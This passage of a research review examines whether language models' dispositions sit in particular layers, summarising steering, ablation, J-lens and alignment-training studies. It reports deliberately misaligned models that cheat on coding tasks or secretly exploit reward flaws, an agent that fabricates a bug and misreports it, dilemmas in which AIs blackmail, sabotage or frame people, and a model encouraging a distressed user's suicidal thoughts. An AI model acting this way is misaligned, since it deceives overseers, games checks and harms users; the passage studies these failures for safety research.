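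In one study, researchers chose a layer, a direction and a steering strength on training examples, then tested those fixed settings once on the test examples. Steering replaced 72 to 100 percent of the unnecessary questions with correct actions, whereas random directions changed at most one case in any model. The best layer was between 55 and 81 percent of depth, depending on the model. This is good evidence that the state at that layer can control the decision. But the chosen strength pushed activations well beyond the level they usually reach when the model acts. At that usual level, steering changed only 12 to 20 percent of cases in four of the models and 75 percent in the fifth, Phi-4.

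In four models, the activations correctly represented the request as unambiguous even when the model asked a clarifying question. Interventions showed that changing this representation did not affect the decision to ask, which probes alone would have missed. Improving the model's ability to recognise ambiguity would therefore probably not have solved the problem.

The researchers then tried to make the correction permanent by training an adapter only in the layers they had identified. The adapter reliably met all their criteria in only one model, Qwen2.5-3B. In three others, ordinary imitation training on the same data worked better, and in Phi-4 the outcome varied between runs. So even with careful controls, finding where activations control a decision didn't reliably show which weights to train.

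Zavattari and colleagues had also written a rule to predict which models would benefit from training only those layers. It failed on the first model from a new family. They revised it before testing more models, and the revised rule failed too. If they had fitted a rule after seeing all five results, it could have matched every model without showing that it could predict new results.

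## Do a model's core dispositions reside in particular layers?

Zavattari and colleagues studied one narrow choice, between asking a question and acting. A core disposition such as honesty covers far more. An honest model admits mistakes in a progress report, refuses to mislead a customer, and would also be honest in situations that nobody has tested. The disposition is the pattern of how likely the model is to act honestly in each of a very large set of situations. It is much simpler to check whether a model knows a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in, because that takes only a question or two.

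An activation comes from one run of the model on one text, so it can show that a disposition is active in that run but not how widely the model has that disposition across other situations. Suppose model A is honest in every setting, while model B is honest in chats but fakes results when it works alone on code. During a chat, both might have the same "honest" direction active at the same layer, and measuring that chat would not reveal the difference between them.

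A disposition persists from one conversation to the next, but activations disappear when a run ends. Only the weights remain, so strictly speaking a disposition can be stored only in them. But training may have arranged the weights so that they act through the same few activations each time. In that case, it would make some sense to say that the disposition is located in the layers where those activations occur.

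### Three views

On the shared-representation view, a few representations at middle depth carry a model's dispositions. This would be efficient, because the model could compute "this would mislead someone" once and many later components could use the result, whether the output is a report, a sales pitch or medical advice. Middle depth is plausible because early layers don't yet represent the situation fully and the last layers are selecting the next word. The view also explains why training on one kind of bad advice can make a model misbehave in general, since such training may shift a representation that many behaviours share.

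The persona experiments offer some support. Lu and colleagues needed only 4 to 19 directions, depending on the model, to account for 70 percent of the variation among hundreds of roles, in a space with thousands of dimensions. But they did this analysis at only one layer, so it provides no evidence about depth.

On the distributed view, dispositions are spread over the weights of many layers and only pass through such representations. A direction in the residual stream does nothing by itself. For "misleading" to change a progress report, lower layers have to detect that the report would mislead, and higher layers have to use that information to produce an admission. Training can strengthen or weaken either part. Zong and colleagues' transplants in the Llama pair fit this view, because transplanting the MLP blocks together restored far more refusals than transplanting them one at a time.

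On the whole-system view, a disposition belongs to the model together with the text it is processing, so it has no location, just as a boat's tendency to stay upright depends on its hull, its load and the sea and isn't located in any one plank. The same weights can produce a careful assistant or a demon, depending on the prompt. Lu and colleagues found that coding and how-to questions kept models in their default persona, while conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own nature, often drew them away from it. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, although its weights had not changed. They conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant persona.

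These views make different predictions.

| View | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared representation | Removing the same few representations changes conduct in many unrelated situations | Each kind of situation requires a different removal |
| Distributed | Copying the trained weights of a few layers into an untrained model transfers only a small part of the disposition | A few layers transfer nearly all of it |
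| Whole system | The effect of a local change depends strongly on the context | One local change has much the same effect everywhere |

The shared-representation and distributed views are hard to tell apart by ablation, because both imply that removing a representation can change behaviour. They differ on how much the disposition depends on the rest of the network.

### What post-training changes in the workspace

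*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a post-trained Claude model with its base model, using the J-lens to list the words each model was disposed to say. In one prompt, a user says they took Tylenol and "all my pain is gone". The researchers applied the lens at the word "is", before the model's turn to answer. The post-trained model's list included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg, and "safe" when it was a standard 1,000 mg. The base model's list had words such as "pain" and "feels" for both doses.

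The same thing happened with nine prompts in which a user mentioned a bereavement while asking about something practical. Words such as "sorry" and "grief" were near the top of both models' lists during the reply. While the models were still reading the message, however, these words appeared more strongly in the post-trained model. Post-training therefore seems to bring the Assistant's reactions into the workspace earlier. The reactions themselves may not be new, because the base model gave similar replies.

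Some effects of post-training also persisted when the model played someone else. Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 play 40 characters and continue 12 long conversations in which the Assistant had gradually changed character. At the start of the model's turn, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked high in the lens, but not when the model was simply Claude, or in the base model. Something connected with the default persona apparently remains active, which is a problem for a strong form of the whole-system view, in which a new role completely replaces the old one.

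But a reaction in the workspace doesn't always affect behaviour. In another test, the researchers took choices on which Sonnet 4.5 had a clear preference, such as between animal welfare and low food prices, and began its reply with the option it preferred less. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet the model went on to argue for the imposed option in 88 percent of cases. When the imposed opening was an obvious mistake, the model argued for it only 3 percent of the time. A researcher who read only the lens would have overestimated how firmly the model holds to its preferences.

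Gurnee and colleagues also examined two models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. One had learned to cheat on coding tasks, and later safety training had corrected its behaviour in chats but not in coding. When this model began to answer ordinary coding requests, such as one for a program that checks credit-card numbers, the lens showed "fake", "secretly" and "trick". The lens showed no such signal on other kinds of prompts, which matches the model's behaviour. The other model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this aim. For this model, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" on every kind of prompt, even "What is 17 times 23?"

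One trained-in disposition left a trace almost everywhere, while the other left a trace only in the context where it operated. These traces are correlations, and the two comparisons don't show that the words caused the misbehaviour.

### Training a model to state its principles

A more direct test is to change what a model would say about a situation and then measure how it acts in that situation. If silent reasoning uses the same representations as speech, a model trained to talk about honesty when interrupted should also act more honestly without being interrupted. Gurnee and colleagues tried this method, which they call counterfactual reflection training, on Claude Haiku 4.5.

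The researchers gave the model ten thousand tasks, stopped each at a random turn, and inserted a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To get good answers, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. They then trained the model to produce the same answers without the principles in the prompt. The training covered only these answers, not the honest actions themselves.

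The researchers tested the model on two benchmarks without asking it to reflect. In one, the model has to write a progress report after an AI agent has failed to find a software bug and secretly created one. In the other, the model plays a professional whose instructions contain a hidden order to deceive, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. A score of 0 means the model openly reveals the deception, and 1 means it fully goes along with it.

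After training, words such as "honestly", "ethical" and "truth" appeared more often in the J-lens while the model read the test prompts. The researchers then ablated the J-lens vectors for the ethics-related words whose frequency had increased most.

| Benchmark | Original model | After reflection training | Original, with ablation | Trained, with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
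| Hidden order to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

For the fabricated bug, ablation removed nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the original model, which is strong evidence that the better behaviour depended on the representations that training had introduced. The evidence from the other benchmark, where lower scores are better, is weaker. Ablation raised the trained model's score by 0.18, but it also raised the original model's by 0.10, so part of the increase may be unrelated to the training. With the vectors removed from both models, the trained model still scored 0.25 lower than the original, compared with 0.33 lower before. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest of the improvement depends on other words, or on changes that the lens doesn't capture.

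The experiment supports the idea that shared representations carry at least some of a disposition, but these representations were numerous and spread across a wide range of layers. The researchers removed vectors for 176 words in one benchmark and 63 in the other, throughout a workspace that covers more than half of the network. They chose the words separately for each benchmark, so a stricter test of the shared-representation view would remove the words found with one benchmark and measure behaviour on the other.

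The ablation also does not show where training stored the change. Lower layers may have learned to write the vector for "honest" in more situations, upper layers may have learned to respond to it more strongly, or both. Removing the vector would cause the same fall in performance in each case.

In another experiment, suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was in a test changed its conduct in a minority of runs, but in most runs it still declined to do harm on ethical grounds. The same good conduct can therefore have more than one cause. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that some conduct may not depend on the workspace. Routine computations can bypass it, and a harmful behaviour might too if training has reinforced it often enough. If this is right, a disposition could change location as it becomes habitual, starting as an explicit consideration in the workspace and becoming a direct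 link from situation to action.

### How far alignment training generalises

If a model's values were stored in one place, training that improved its values in one setting should improve its conduct in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of training on fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can serve its goals by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Haiku 4.5 or their base models.

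Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the tests reduced misconduct only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also contained ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. Yet Kutasov and colleagues report that this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

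A different dataset, made up of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, worked better. The AI in these conversations has no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. About 3 million tokens of this data improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of the imitation dilemmas, and the resulting model also did best in the broader audit. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution more closely, the rate of misconduct was 19 percent.

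Training on documents also generalised. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on texts about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, most of which had nothing to do with blackmail, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In related experiments, the benefits of training on documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. According to a summary on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, a similar result from May 2026 showed that teaching models the content of the document that specifies their behaviour improved how they generalised from later alignment training.

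These successes come from a search for methods that generalise, so they don't show what alignment training usually does. Lindsey (2026) gives a less favourable general assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*, from December, seven months after the results of Kutasov and colleagues. The update says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

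*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) also provides evidence on the other side. In this study, AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark that the agents had not used and in audits with longer conversations. They worked on models up to 4.7 times larger too, but this shows that the methods carry over, not the learned dispositions, because weights can't be moved between models of different sizes. Each agent worked on one problem at a time, and generalising within one problem is easier than generalising from giving advice to acting alone.

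The narrow results are evidence against a single component that holds the model's values and controls all its conduct. Training on imitation dilemmas changed the model's behaviour in such dilemmas, but if it had changed a general commitment, the audit results should have improved too. It must have changed something more specific, perhaps how the model recognises and handles that type of scenario. The advice data suggest that some component is shared, since advising a user and acting alone must have something in common for one to affect the other. A shared component combined with many specific ones would explain both results. Kutasov and colleagues measured behaviour and say they don't fully understand why their methods work, so the shared component could be a representation, a set of weights, or a general way of reasoning that the model writes out.

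### A different name, a different model

The best evidence for the whole-system view comes from changing the model's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when Kutasov and colleagues gave it another name than when they called it Claude. They think the other name leads the model to treat the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fall back on what it learned in pretraining about how fictional AIs behave. Models also gave different answers to "what do you think" and "what does Claude think", even after training on the constitution, and the difference persisted in Opus 4.5. Some of the good conduct evidently depends on the model acting as a character called Claude, which it doesn't always do.

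The conduct may still have a location, because the name may work by activating a persona representation. The shared-representation view could then explain the result equally well. Researchers could decide between this view and the whole-system view by patching mid-depth activations from the Claude run into the run with the other name, at the tokens that follow the name. If good conduct returned, a representation at that depth would be carrying the effect of the name. If it returned only when they replaced activations at nearly every layer and position, that would support the whole-system view.

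A similar test on drifting conversations supports a local representation. When Lu and colleagues capped activations along the Assistant Axis in the conversation with the distressed user, the harmful replies became less severe. The conversation had therefore changed the model's conduct at least partly through a direction that researchers could identify and constrain. This rules out the strongest whole-system claim, that no local change can stabilise conduct when the context shifts. Context may still strongly influence which disposition a model shows.

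Weight transplants would be the decisive test of the distributed view. Zong and colleagues tried them for refusal and found that no small group of layers restored most of the behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's results also support the distributed view, because misbehaviour they had blocked at one layer eventually returned by another route. But refusal is a much narrower tendency than honesty. Reflection training would allow a better test, since the original and trained versions of Haiku 4.5 share an architecture and differ only in that training. Anthropic could copy the changed weights into the original model a few layers at a time and repeat both honesty benchmarks. If layers below the workspace were enough to reproduce the improvement, training would mainly have taught the model to recognise when honesty matters. If upper layers were enough, it would have taught the model to act on what it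 could already recognise.
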